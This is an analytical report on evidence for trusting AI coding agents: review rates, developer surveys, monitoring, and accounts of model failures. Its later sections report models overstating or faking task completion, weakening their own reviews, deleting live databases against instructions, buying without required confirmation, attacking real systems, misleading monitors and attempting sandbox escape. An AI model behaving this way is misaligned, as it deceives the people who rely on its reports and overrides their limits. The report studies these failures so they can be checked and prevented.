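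In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 61.4% of the agents' pull requests in the subset had no recorded review and only 15.9% had recorded human involvement. In projects where the dataset also contained pull requests written by people, humans took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of those by people. Their figures imply that humans took part in reviewing only about 10% of the agents' pull requests in the remaining projects. The low overall rate therefore seems to depend more on the project than on whether an agent wrote the code.

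Even when people take part in reviewing agent-written and human-written pull requests at similar rates, they may not scrutinise them equally. About 26% of human comments on the agents' pull requests in the shared projects were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on pull requests by people. Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and someone may read a pull request carefully without leaving a comment. *VeeReview* (2026) found no suitable human-written pull request from the same projects to compare with 2,194 of 3,760 agent-written ones.

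Merge rates also depend on the sample. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code, more than half of them without changes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which covers several agents in projects with at least 500 stars, found a rate of about 61%. Cursor (2026) reports that maintainers merged 67% of the pull requests from one-turn conversations with its cloud agents, but 59% of those from the longest conversations, which may have involved harder tasks.

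A merge also records only that someone accepted the code, and faults may appear later. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) therefore tracks how often merged agent-written changes need a follow-up fix, compared with changes written by people under the same conditions. It also cites a study by Rahman and Shihab, which found that developers modified agent-written code less often than human-written code, but more often to correct a fault than to adapt it to new needs. The shop team could track follow-up fixes in its own records by counting how many of each model's fixes later needed repair, and comparing A and B only on similar tickets.

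## What developers and companies say they allow

Usage records show what people let agents do, but seldom why. In surveys and interviews, researchers can ask people for their reasons and about the work they never give to an agent, which the records don't include.

### Where developers draw the line

In the most detailed survey of this kind, *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) emailed 8,000 Microsoft developers and received 1,193 responses. Developers picked two or three areas of their work and, for each, wrote where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle. After removing incomplete, careless and very thin answers, the researchers had 1,535 answers, each about one task, from 448 developers.

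Three AI models from different companies then sorted the answers into five levels by majority vote. At the first level, the developer does everything. At the second, AI makes suggestions. At the third, AI does the work, but the developer must approve it before it takes effect. At the fourth, AI goes ahead unless the developer vetoes it, and at the fifth, AI works with almost no human involvement. Each answer was assigned the highest level that the developer's words allowed. Two researchers also sorted a sample of the answers and agreed closely with the models.

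In 74% of answers, developers wanted to approve AI's work before it took effect, or gave AI an even smaller role. They accepted a veto in 10% and almost no involvement in 16%. The limit depended heavily on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Typical limit | Odds of accepting more autonomy, compared with development |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, code review and security | AI does it, developer approves | 1.67 times |
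| Development | AI does it, developer approves | – |
| Infrastructure and operations | AI does it, developer approves | 0.79 times (could be chance) |
| Design and planning | AI suggests | 0.42 times |
| Mentoring, learning, communication and documentation | AI suggests | 0.33 times |

Developers also drew distinctions within these areas. Many would let AI generate tests or scan for security problems but wanted to keep control of code review and the security assessment before a merge. They were fairly willing to let AI write documentation, but several wanted it kept out of mentoring.

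The 74% figure is approximate. About 8% of answers fell between two levels, and the researchers counted those at the lower one, so the share accepting work without required approval could be as high as 34% rather than 26%. The researchers did not ask developers directly about approval, and someone who wrote only "generate my tests" may not have thought about it. The first question was also about the next few years, so the answers describe what developers would like, which may differ from the permissions they give today.

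### Reasons other than reliability

Developers also rated how important and demanding each task was, how much they identified with it and how accountable they felt for the result. Feeling accountable mattered most when they were deciding whether AI should produce the work at all. A one-standard-deviation increase in accountability was associated with 18% lower odds of allowing it. One developer explained the reluctance by saying that in code review, "marking my approval puts my name on it".

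How strongly developers identified with a task mattered more when they chose whether AI could proceed without needing approval. Each standard deviation increase in identification was associated with 22% lower odds of allowing this. Some developers enjoyed the work and didn't want to give it away, however well AI could do it.

More demanding tasks had the opposite effect, with 20% higher odds of developers letting AI go ahead without required approval. A heavy workload is a poor reason to trust a model, because it doesn't make the model more accurate. If AI also makes more mistakes on these tasks, developers could give it the most freedom where it most needs checking.

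Developers with more AI experience and a higher tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy, while years of software experience made no clear difference. Together, the measured factors explained only about 7% of the variation in answers. Consistent differences between individuals explained roughly another 42%, so two colleagues can disagree about the same task for reasons the survey didn't capture.

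Choudhuri and colleagues left trust out of their analysis because they wanted to study whether AI should do a task, not whether it could. That makes the result for identity harder to interpret, because developers who identify with a task may also know it best and so notice more of AI's mistakes on it.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, measured both kinds of reason together. They asked 289 American adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life, with each person rating one task per area. The main question was how much of a task people would want AI to do if it could do all of it. On a scale from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount"), average answers ranged from 2.40 for travel to 1.51 for mental health, with communication at 2.37 and professional work at 1.96. Only 15% of answers were "the entire amount", and 16% were "none".

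Trust was the strongest predictor of delegation. Each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, went with 0.47 points more delegation. Among people with the same level of trust, each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling went with 0.08 points less delegation. Concern about meaning therefore seems to matter separately from reliability, but much less on average. Worry about privacy made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for trust and the other factors.

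Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of a task while they keep the final say. Their evidence that people want the final say is thinner. When participants described how they wanted AI to do a task, they asked it to carry out the work itself in 48% of the usable answers, but explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8%. The question didn't cover approval, so the share who want it could be much higher.

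These reasons affect what would persuade someone to grant more autonomy. A lower failure rate might convince a developer who worries about mistakes, but not one who enjoys the work. A developer who feels accountable might want a way to see and undo what the agent did. When Wu and colleagues asked about granting more autonomy, in 59% of the answers developers called for agents that work within limits, show what they are doing or let people reverse their actions. One participant wanted "a persistent, reviewable action log".

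*To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) reports similar demands from 860 Microsoft developers, including explicit limits on an agent's authority and access only to what it needs. It probably doesn't independently confirm Choudhuri and colleagues' results, because they also had 860 developers left before removing those with very thin written answers.

### Trusting the checks instead of the model

Some developers trust the checks on a model's work instead of deciding whether to trust the model itself. Scholl, Lammert and Betz, who interviewed 26 professional developers in six countries, called this "trust laundering". The developers first tested whether the code worked, then reviewed how it fitted the system's architecture, and then checked whether it followed their design principles.

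Suppose the shop team uses this approach with model A. The model writes a fix. If the fix passes the tests, a developer checks that it belongs in that part of the system and that other people can maintain it. The developer can accept the fix without a firm opinion of A, as long as the checks would have caught a bad fix.

The model still matters. If 10% of A's fixes and 2% of B's are faulty, and the checks catch 90% of the faults from either model, then about 10 of every 1,000 fixes from A will reach the shop with a fault, compared with 2 from B. The checks make both models safer but leave A five times as likely as B to cause a problem. Extra layers of checks help only if they catch different faults. Three layers that each miss 20% of faults would together miss 0.8% if their misses were independent, but 20% if they all missed the same ones.

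In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), a group of software architects gave a similar account of their trust in AI. They accepted work they didn't fully understand if they could estimate how much damage it might do, and checked it thoroughly if the stakes were high. They also thought existing tests and quality tools should apply to AI's code as they do to people's. One said nothing had changed, and that it was "the same level of distrust".

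When an agent writes the tests as well as the code, the tests may not reveal that it misunderstood the task. Suppose a ticket says that refunds should exclude shipping costs, but the agent reads it as saying they should include them. It writes code that refunds shipping and a test that expects shipping to be refunded, so the test passes. The test can still catch a crash or an arithmetic error, but not the misreading, because it only compares the code with the agent's own understanding of the ticket. An agent that can edit existing tests might also change one that its code fails.

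Yet writing tests is one of the jobs developers most readily give to agents. Test generation was among the tasks the Microsoft developers would delegate furthest. In a 2025 survey of 99 experienced developers, 19 described agents as suitable for writing tests and 2 described them as unsuitable. A team that trusts an agent's code because of tests the agent wrote is still trusting the agent.

People can avoid this by setting the expected results themselves and preventing the agent from changing them. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) takes this approach much further, with agents that build software whose correctness a computer can prove. It warns that agents can just as easily produce convincing evidence for incorrect software. Its method therefore protects the specifications, which state what the software must do, and accepts a result only with a machine-checked certificate. It concludes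 that people should now focus on the specifications. Proving that the refund code meets its specification would not help if the specification were wrong.

Developers can also lose track of what they are relying on. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a developer who approves an architecture written by one agent and then has another agent build on it. The developer never rereads the architecture line by line, so trusting the second agent's code also means trusting the first agent's work. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) argues that agents produce too much for anyone to inspect in full, and that people should check selected evidence instead. People who do this must also trust how the evidence was selected.

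The most serious gap for the shop team is that tests check code before it goes live, but an agent can also do damage while it works. For example, it could run a command that erases the orders table, and testing the finished fix would not restore the orders.

### How experienced developers supervised agents in 2025

The survey of 99 developers comes from *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, at UC San Diego and Cornell, also watched 13 other experienced developers work with agents for 45 minutes each.

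Nine of the 13 developers let an agent write code for work within their expertise, and all nine carefully reviewed every change. Three others, who had unfamiliar tasks, watched the agent's decisions and tested what the program did, but didn't necessarily read its code. So the developers least able to judge the code relied most on its visible behaviour, which wouldn't reveal a fault that appeared only in unusual conditions. Participants also had the agent work in small steps. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once.

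Survey respondents favoured agents for simple tasks (33 called them suitable and 1 unsuitable) and for following a well-defined plan (28 to 2). Fewer called them suitable than unsuitable for deployment and related infrastructure (3 to 8), code that needed no changes or checking (5 to 23), and high-stakes or privacy-sensitive work (0 to 8). No respondent described agents as suitable for working entirely on their own.

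Huang and colleagues found these respondents through public GitHub projects related to AI, and only 6% of the 4,141 people they emailed replied. They sought out people likely to be enthusiastic, which makes the lack of support for full autonomy more striking. But the counts come from free-text answers, so a developer who didn't mention a task expressed no view on it. The study took place between August and October 2025, and current agents may easily handle some of the tasks that respondents called unsuitable.

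An older study suggests that close involvement once improved results. For *Sharp Tools* (2025), Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent on 33 open issues in projects they had already contributed to. The developers resolved about half of the issues. Those who worked through an issue step by step succeeded more often than those who asked the agent to solve it in one go. However, the step-by-step group had trouble trusting the agent's answers and working with it on tests and debugging. The developers chose their own approach, so the difference in success may partly reflect the issues they were working on. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is long out of date, and a newer model may need much less step-by-step help.

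### What companies say they allow

Companies seem to have become more cautious during the summer of 2026. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys by VentureBeat, a technology news site. VentureBeat asked whether organisations let agents change live systems based only on automated tests, with no human review. Among organisations that deploy autonomous agents, the share that allowed some of these changes, or were working towards allowing them within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

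The 56% combines the 32% of companies that already let specific low-risk agents or changes skip review with the 24% that were still working towards doing so. This doesn't mean that most companies would trust an agent with anything important.

The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them from organisations that deploy agents. A random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about nine points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall this large. But the samples weren't random. A separate group of VentureBeat readers and panel members chose to take part each month, so the change could reflect who answered.

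Plumb considers one difference between the groups. People with the final say over AI purchases made up 53% of respondents in August, compared with 44% in July. That can't explain the fall, because they were more permissive than respondents as a whole in both months, and their own figure fell from 88% to 61%. But other differences might explain it. The share of respondents using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% over the same month. Companies rarely adopt a product that quickly, which suggests the two groups differed in more than their opinions.

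Of VentureBeat's August respondents whose organisations test before deployment, 61% said that at least one agent or other AI feature that had passed internal tests had caused a failure that customers saw within the past year. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), published in July and based on 157 enterprises, found that about half had experienced this and only one in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation.

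These figures show that a release can pass its tests and still fail, but not how often tests miss a problem. If each release had a 1% chance of passing its tests and then failing in front of customers, a company with 100 releases a year would have a 63% chance of at least one such failure. A company with many releases could therefore have fairly good tests and still count towards the 61%.

In a much larger survey, companies believed they had granted AI a similar amount of autonomy. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes answers from 3,600 decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. For each of five kinds of AI, more than half said their teams' systems could either act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. Some of those systems, such as predictive analytics, are very different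 from a coding agent. The 87% in the title said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI.

Managers may not know what AI their company is running. Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 25% reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions. Developers also told Scholl and colleagues about "compliance theater" and a disconnect with management, so a manager's answer may not describe what developers do.

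### Why people's answers can differ from their behaviour

In most of their answers, the Microsoft developers kept a required approval, while Claude Code's records show more experienced users approving fewer actions by hand. The same developer could do both, for example by letting an agent run every command on a separate branch without asking, then reading the finished change before merging it. In the Microsoft study, that would count as requiring approval, because nothing takes effect until the developer agrees. This works for code, but it doesn't protect against actions that take effect at once, such as deleting a table or sending an email.

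Developers who want to approve an agent's work don't necessarily examine it closely. Wu and colleagues found that developers who considered monitoring an agent more demanding were also more likely to agree that they had approved code they didn't fully understand. Those developers could truthfully say that they require approval, even if they catch very few problems when they review the code.

People may also change their minds once an agent acts. Communication was among the areas that Wheeler and colleagues' participants were most willing to delegate, and in a quarter of their answers about it, they would have given AI the whole task. But the students in the OpenClaw study objected when an agent sent an email without asking. The two studies had different tasks and participants, so comparing them doesn't directly test whether people change their minds, but Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge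 that preferences about imagined tasks may change after real errors or benefits.

Stated willingness is most useful for finding out what people object to and why. If someone on the shop team won't let either model touch payments because they would be responsible for the result, more evidence about the models' failure rates may not change their mind. Their answer is weak evidence of whether A or B deserves more freedom, or of what they will approve late on a busy afternoon. Researchers could measure the difference between what people say they allow and what they actually allow by comparing their answers with their permission settings and approval records. Choudhuri and colleagues couldn't do this because their survey was anonymous.

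## Reports from experienced users and accounts of failures

Some people who use AI models all day have published detailed accounts of how the models behave. They describe failures that usage records and surveys mostly miss, such as an agent reporting that it has finished a job when it hasn't. The accounts also disagree, sometimes about the same behaviour.

### Two judgements from daily use

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2026) wrote mainly about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then claimed to have finished. It tended to skip the tricky parts, especially when it was hard to check whether it had done them.

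In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model described the old code as a way to keep the program compatible. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

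Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly incomplete, but Greenblatt saw it cheat much more. On some kinds of very hard tasks, it cheated well over half the time. For example, models asked to build a working cyberattack sometimes simulated most of the steps and presented the result as a full success.

Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking", a learned tendency to make work look good, possibly at the expense of other aims. Greenblatt suspects it comes from how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training, but doesn't think these models have coherent hostile goals, and hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell a clear, obviously deliberate lie. Greenblatt also can't always distinguish misalignment from a lack of ability. The report describes this use of the models as unusual, with very hard tasks and agents that run unattended for a long time.

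Another AI safety researcher reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a November 2025 essay, finding models to be nice, somewhat naive and increasingly good at doing what their developers intend. The researcher found that they rarely became dishonest unless the situation suggested that the user wanted it. In one well-known test, a model playing a stock trader acted on an insider tip, but its managers had been pressing it for results. The model almost never did this when its instructions strongly discouraged it.

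The researcher had also seen less cheating than expected from models trained by trial and error, and noted that models admit to cheating when asked. The researcher inferred that existing methods would probably be enough to align more capable models too, but wasn't certain, still wanted precautions, and invited readers to send counter-evidence.

One reader replied to a researcher that models lied to them every day by inventing quotations and disabling tests. The researcher agreed that disabling a test and claiming success was lying, but thought the latest models rarely did it. Invented quotations seemed more like clumsy mistakes than deliberate deception to the researcher.

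The strongest reply to Greenblatt came from an employee of an AI company, who accepted that the problem was more common than they had thought. But they pointed out that current models weren't doing what many researchers had feared from models this capable, such as pursuing harmful goals across many situations or strategically undermining oversight. The employee thought Greenblatt had found shallow habits, which are easier to detect and less dangerous, though still serious for anyone who wants to hand difficult research to AI. Greenblatt agreed with much of this, but was less sure that people would notice if a model concealed its mistakes strategically and very rarely.

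### Why careful users disagree

These writers agree about much of what the models did, but they differ partly because they use different standards. The November essay and the company employee compared models with what researchers had feared. Greenblatt compared them with human colleagues and would consider a colleague who behaved this way "pathologically dishonest". The shop team needs a narrower standard, which is whether it can believe the report an agent leaves in the morning.

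People also differ over whether a false report is a mistake or a lie. One reader of the November essay rarely felt lied to, partly because they asked questions a model could answer, and partly because they counted a false statement as a lie only if the speaker knew the truth and hid it.

The direction of a model's false reports can help show whether they come from carelessness or bias. A careless model should sometimes report a failure when its work has succeeded. If nearly all of its false reports overstate its success, its training has probably given it a bias towards looking good, whether or not it intends to deceive. Greenblatt almost never saw a model raise doubts about its own work without being asked. More capable models should make fewer honest mistakes, but their misleading reports could be more convincing.

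The problems users see also depend on the kind of work. One reader who had never seen a model appear to cheat deliberately in a chat window watched Claude Code write a special case just to make one failing test pass. Greenblatt expected fewer problems for people who work closely with a model on ordinary software, but they still occur there. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay wrote that several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke a test in Claude Code and then said the test had already been failing, almost always without checking.

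Greenblatt also found that misbehaviour was more common near the limits of what a model could do. A user who gives a model only work it can easily finish may never see it cover up a failure, because it rarely fails, and will see much less of this behaviour than someone who gives the same model harder and harder work until it fails.

Small differences in version and settings can also change a user's impression. The reader who complained about invented quotations had asked ChatGPT for passages from a scanned document. The researcher repeated the prompt with the same document. The free version immediately reported that it couldn't read the file. The paid version, on its default setting, gave a short quotation from memory that happened to be genuine, and reported the problem only after the researcher asked for a longer one. A third configuration found genuine quotations elsewhere on the web but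 didn't mention that it couldn't read the file. Four people who each saw one of these conversations could reasonably disagree about whether ChatGPT is honest.

A larger context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, can also hide a flaw in the model's behaviour. Opus 4.5 tended to stop early as it approached the end of its 200,000-token window. Opus 4.6 had a window of 1 million tokens, so it usually stopped later. Greenblatt thinks the larger window explains most of the improvement, and that the underlying tendency to stop early became only moderately weaker.

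### How thin a comparison between models can be

Greenblatt had also heard from some people that sloppiness and overselling were less of a problem in Codex, but that it was less competent at tasks that were loosely specified or harder to check. These reports are limited evidence for trusting OpenAI's models more than Anthropic's, because Greenblatt doesn't say how many people reported this, which versions they used or whether they gave both companies' models the same work. Codex is also a harness, so the difference could come from its instructions and tools as well as from the model.

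The two remarks may have a common cause. If people find Codex less competent at hard-to-check work, they may give it less of that work, which is where overselling mostly occurs. Suppose two models both misreport the results of 2% of easily checked jobs and 30% of hard-to-check ones. If half of the first model's jobs are hard to check, but only a tenth of the second's are, the first will misreport 16% of its results and the second 4.8%. The first would seem more than three times as bad, although both have the same error rate on each kind of job.

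Greenblatt's comparison of Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 has the same weakness, as Greenblatt acknowledges. Around the time Opus 4.6 came out, Greenblatt began to give models more tasks that seem to invite cheating. Even someone who has used both models for months may therefore not know which cheats more. To find out, the shop team would have to give A and B the same jobs, including some that are hard to check, and examine the results without relying on either model's description of them.

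### Work that is hard to check

When people can't easily check a model's work, a model that hides its failures can earn more trust than a better one that admits them. Suppose that A and B each do 100 jobs for the shop:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the job | 70 | 80 |
| Failed and said so | 10 | 20 |
| Failed but reported success | 20 | 0 |
| Jobs that seem successful | 90 | 80 |

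A team that relies on the reports will prefer A, although B finished more jobs and never misled anyone. False reports of success could also explain part of A's apparent lead on the hard tickets. Thorough checks of even a few jobs would help. A random sample of ten of A's 90 apparent successes would have a 93% chance of including at least one false one, though the team would still need to recognise the fault.

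Training can create the same problem. If graders can't tell finished work from work that only looks finished, they will reward both equally, and making work look finished is often easier. One commenter on Greenblatt's essay called this a classic argument for expecting misalignment. Greenblatt's observations fit that argument, but they don't prove that training was the cause, because Greenblatt couldn't examine how Anthropic had trained the models.

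Greenblatt tried using a second copy of the model as a reviewer. When told to be critical and to ignore existing descriptions of the work, the reviewer gave a reasonable picture in fairly simple cases. On harder work, it failed in several ways. When the working agent launched its own reviewer, it sometimes wrote instructions that produced a milder review. Reviewers often missed cheating unless Greenblatt told them what kind to look for, and even then they occasionally believed the agent's write-up. Runs in which the agent cheated could also get better reviews than honest runs that had achieved more.

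In one project, several agents worked separately on raising a score, and Greenblatt asked another model to combine their approaches and describe the differences. One approach scored high by blatantly cheating. The combining model didn't point this out clearly, so Greenblatt wasted time having it refine the result. When asked, the model immediately said the approach was cheating.

Direct questions therefore seem to work better than general requests for a summary. The models Greenblatt used usually answered honestly when asked whether they had followed all the instructions. A team could also give the reviewer the original request and the finished work but withhold the agent's own account of it. Neither measure is a complete solution. Greenblatt's checklists and reviewers, adapted to particular problems, resolved about 80% of one problem and about 50% of another, but they slowed the work, and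 setting them up required human judgement.

People are vulnerable to persuasive reports too. Greenblatt often felt that a project was going well and later discovered that the model had achieved much less than it seemed. People also tend to update their beliefs slowly, as in Biswas and colleagues' experiment, so a few late discoveries may not undo the trust built by many convincing reports.

### What went wrong in documented incidents

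Some failures, such as a deleted database, are easier to verify than a model's honesty. In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted the live database of a project run by the software investor Jason Lemkin. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes without permission, but it still had the access to make them. It also wrongly said that Lemkin couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones.

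Earlier that year, Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen without asking, for $31.43 including delivery and other charges. OpenAI had designed Operator to request confirmation before a purchase, and acknowledged that this safeguard had failed. The loss was small, but the agent had access to a real payment account, and the confirmation step was the only protection.

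Similar accidents continued in 2026 with much more capable models. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes a Cursor agent running Claude Opus that found an access key in the code while doing a routine task for PocketOS, a startup. The agent used the key to delete the company's live database and its backups. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The developer had given the model unrestricted rights, and backups restored only part of the data.

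In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent was working unsupervised with access to the production server. In all of these cases, the agent had access to something valuable that it didn't need to change. Tighter access would have prevented or reduced the damage, whichever model was running.

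Anthropic has published a much fuller account of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests that one outside partner had built. The models had to attack a fictional target to find a hidden piece of information. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. They also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to released versions, which is standard for such tests.

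In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a package of harmful code on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it.

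A third model, which Anthropic had not released, stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most runs. One good decision may therefore not justify trusting a model, because it can be luck even if the stated reason is good.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures and said the models seemed to have believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing the task. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.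 Ordinary users have far less evidence, so they have even more reason to be careful about inferring a model's intentions from its explanation.

A model's explanation can mislead an automated monitor in the same way. One set of Anthropic's new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the attack as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably in tests. The check used in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth.

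Anthropic notified the affected organisations, tightened its test environments and added tests for these behaviours. It also arranged an independent investigation by METR, with access to transcripts and staff. Anthropic's own investigation is unusually detailed, but the company has a commercial interest in how people interpret these events. METR's findings will therefore matter, especially on whether Anthropic's search missed anything.

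### Why incident reports can't rank models

Claude appears in most of the 2026 cases above, but that doesn't show it is more dangerous than other models. It might be doing more of the work in which such accidents can happen. Suppose model A is reported to have deleted 12 databases and model B three. If A has had eight times as many unsupervised sessions with access to a live database, B deletes databases twice as often per session.

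Even with the right number of sessions, we can't calculate a reliable accident rate, because some accidents never become public. Journalists may give more coverage to accidents involving well-known models, and companies may keep their own mistakes quiet. The agents also had different permissions, so the number of accidents partly reflects how carelessly people set them up.

The incident rate in Anthropic's searches depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. It later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the four incidents it already knew about, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts came from other kinds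 of work, and neither rate measures the risk of an ordinary coding session.

A company that searches more thoroughly for failures will also find more of them. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour. Most weren't known to have caused real-world harm, and some came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. The companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low failure rate produces many cases. In one set of tests, where the task could not be solved inside the sandbox, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts.

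Incident reports are more useful to the shop team as a source of tests. The team could put a spare access key in a copy of its code, or give a test database and a live one similar names, and see what A and B do. Both models would then face the same danger equally often, without putting real orders at risk.

### Doubts inside the AI companies

Employees of AI companies can observe models that nobody outside has used. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The article draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their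 reasoning or gave a false account of it.

Some sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People inside the companies were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. In the replies Mills reports, neither company disputes that the models had been hard to control.

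This testimony deserves some weight because the sources know about tests that outsiders can't see, and their statements could hurt their employers' business. It also fits what the companies have disclosed. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. One of the models involved in Anthropic's four incidents was an unreleased research model.

But two dozen sources can't show how common the view is. If one employee in 50 held it, a company of 3,000 would still have 60 people who could describe it to a reporter, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk. Several sources may also have described the same few tests. The article doesn't give the test results, so readers can't tell how often control failed or under what conditions.

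The report also seems to conflict with Greenblatt's remark in April that company employees were especially likely to consider current models well aligned. The two accounts may come from different employees, and they concern different models. Someone can be satisfied with a released model's behaviour and still think that a more capable one is too dangerous to release. The testimony is therefore of little help to the shop in choosing between A and B, since both are already on the market. It is more useful as a reason not to assume that a future version will deserve the same permissions as the current one.

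### Whether newer models behave better

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problems in the essay would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using AI, and a 45% chance that they would almost completely disappear. The prediction is difficult to test because it concerns tasks that are as hard for the new models as Greenblatt's tasks were for Opus 4.6. A newer model that finishes the old tasks easily has fewer failures to hide, but it might still overstate how well it did on tasks at the edge of its ability.

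Anthropic released Opus 4.7 within days of the essay and said that the new model had reduced many of these behaviours. A commenter who tried it agreed that it was better in some respects, particularly at finishing the whole job. Greenblatt guessed from public documents that Mythos Preview was somewhat better behaved than earlier models, but that its worst actions might be more extreme. Anthropic's risk report says that Mythos Preview, like Opus 4.6, "can sometimes employ concerning actions" to get round obstacles.

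Another example closely resembles Greenblatt's complaints. The Opus 4.7 system card describes a version of Mythos Preview that had never started part of a job. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model invented technical details and said that checking would cause further delay. The card's examples come from various versions of the model, so this may not have been the version customers received.

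Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally become less common across its released models, but that Mythos 5 was unusually bad. In a simulated version of a cybersecurity test like those in the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better or worse in a real one.

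These tests measure recklessness under unusual conditions, not whether a model exaggerates what it has done on an ordinary job, so they don't settle Greenblatt's prediction, which runs until April 2027. They do support Greenblatt's suspicion that a developer's tests can make a model seem better behaved than users will find it. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in the four incidents.

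## Tests that compare the reliability of models

Incident reports can't be used to rank models, because the models do different work with different permissions. Testers avoid this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but most published tests report only the share of tasks each model completes. That figure doesn't show whether a model would succeed if it tried the same task again, or how much harm it does when it fails.

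Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose measuring these things separately. The researchers, at Princeton University, studied how engineers assess reliability in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They settled on four dimensions and twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Measure | What testers record |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
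| | Mix of actions | How similar the kinds of action are from run to run |
| | Order of actions | How similar the sequence of actions is |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and other usage vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Success when tools fail or time out, compared with normal success |
| | Environment | Success after harmless changes, such as renamed data fields |
| | Prompts | Success when the instructions are reworded |
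| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| | Brier score | The average squared gap between confidence and result, subtracted from 1 |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are when it does break one |

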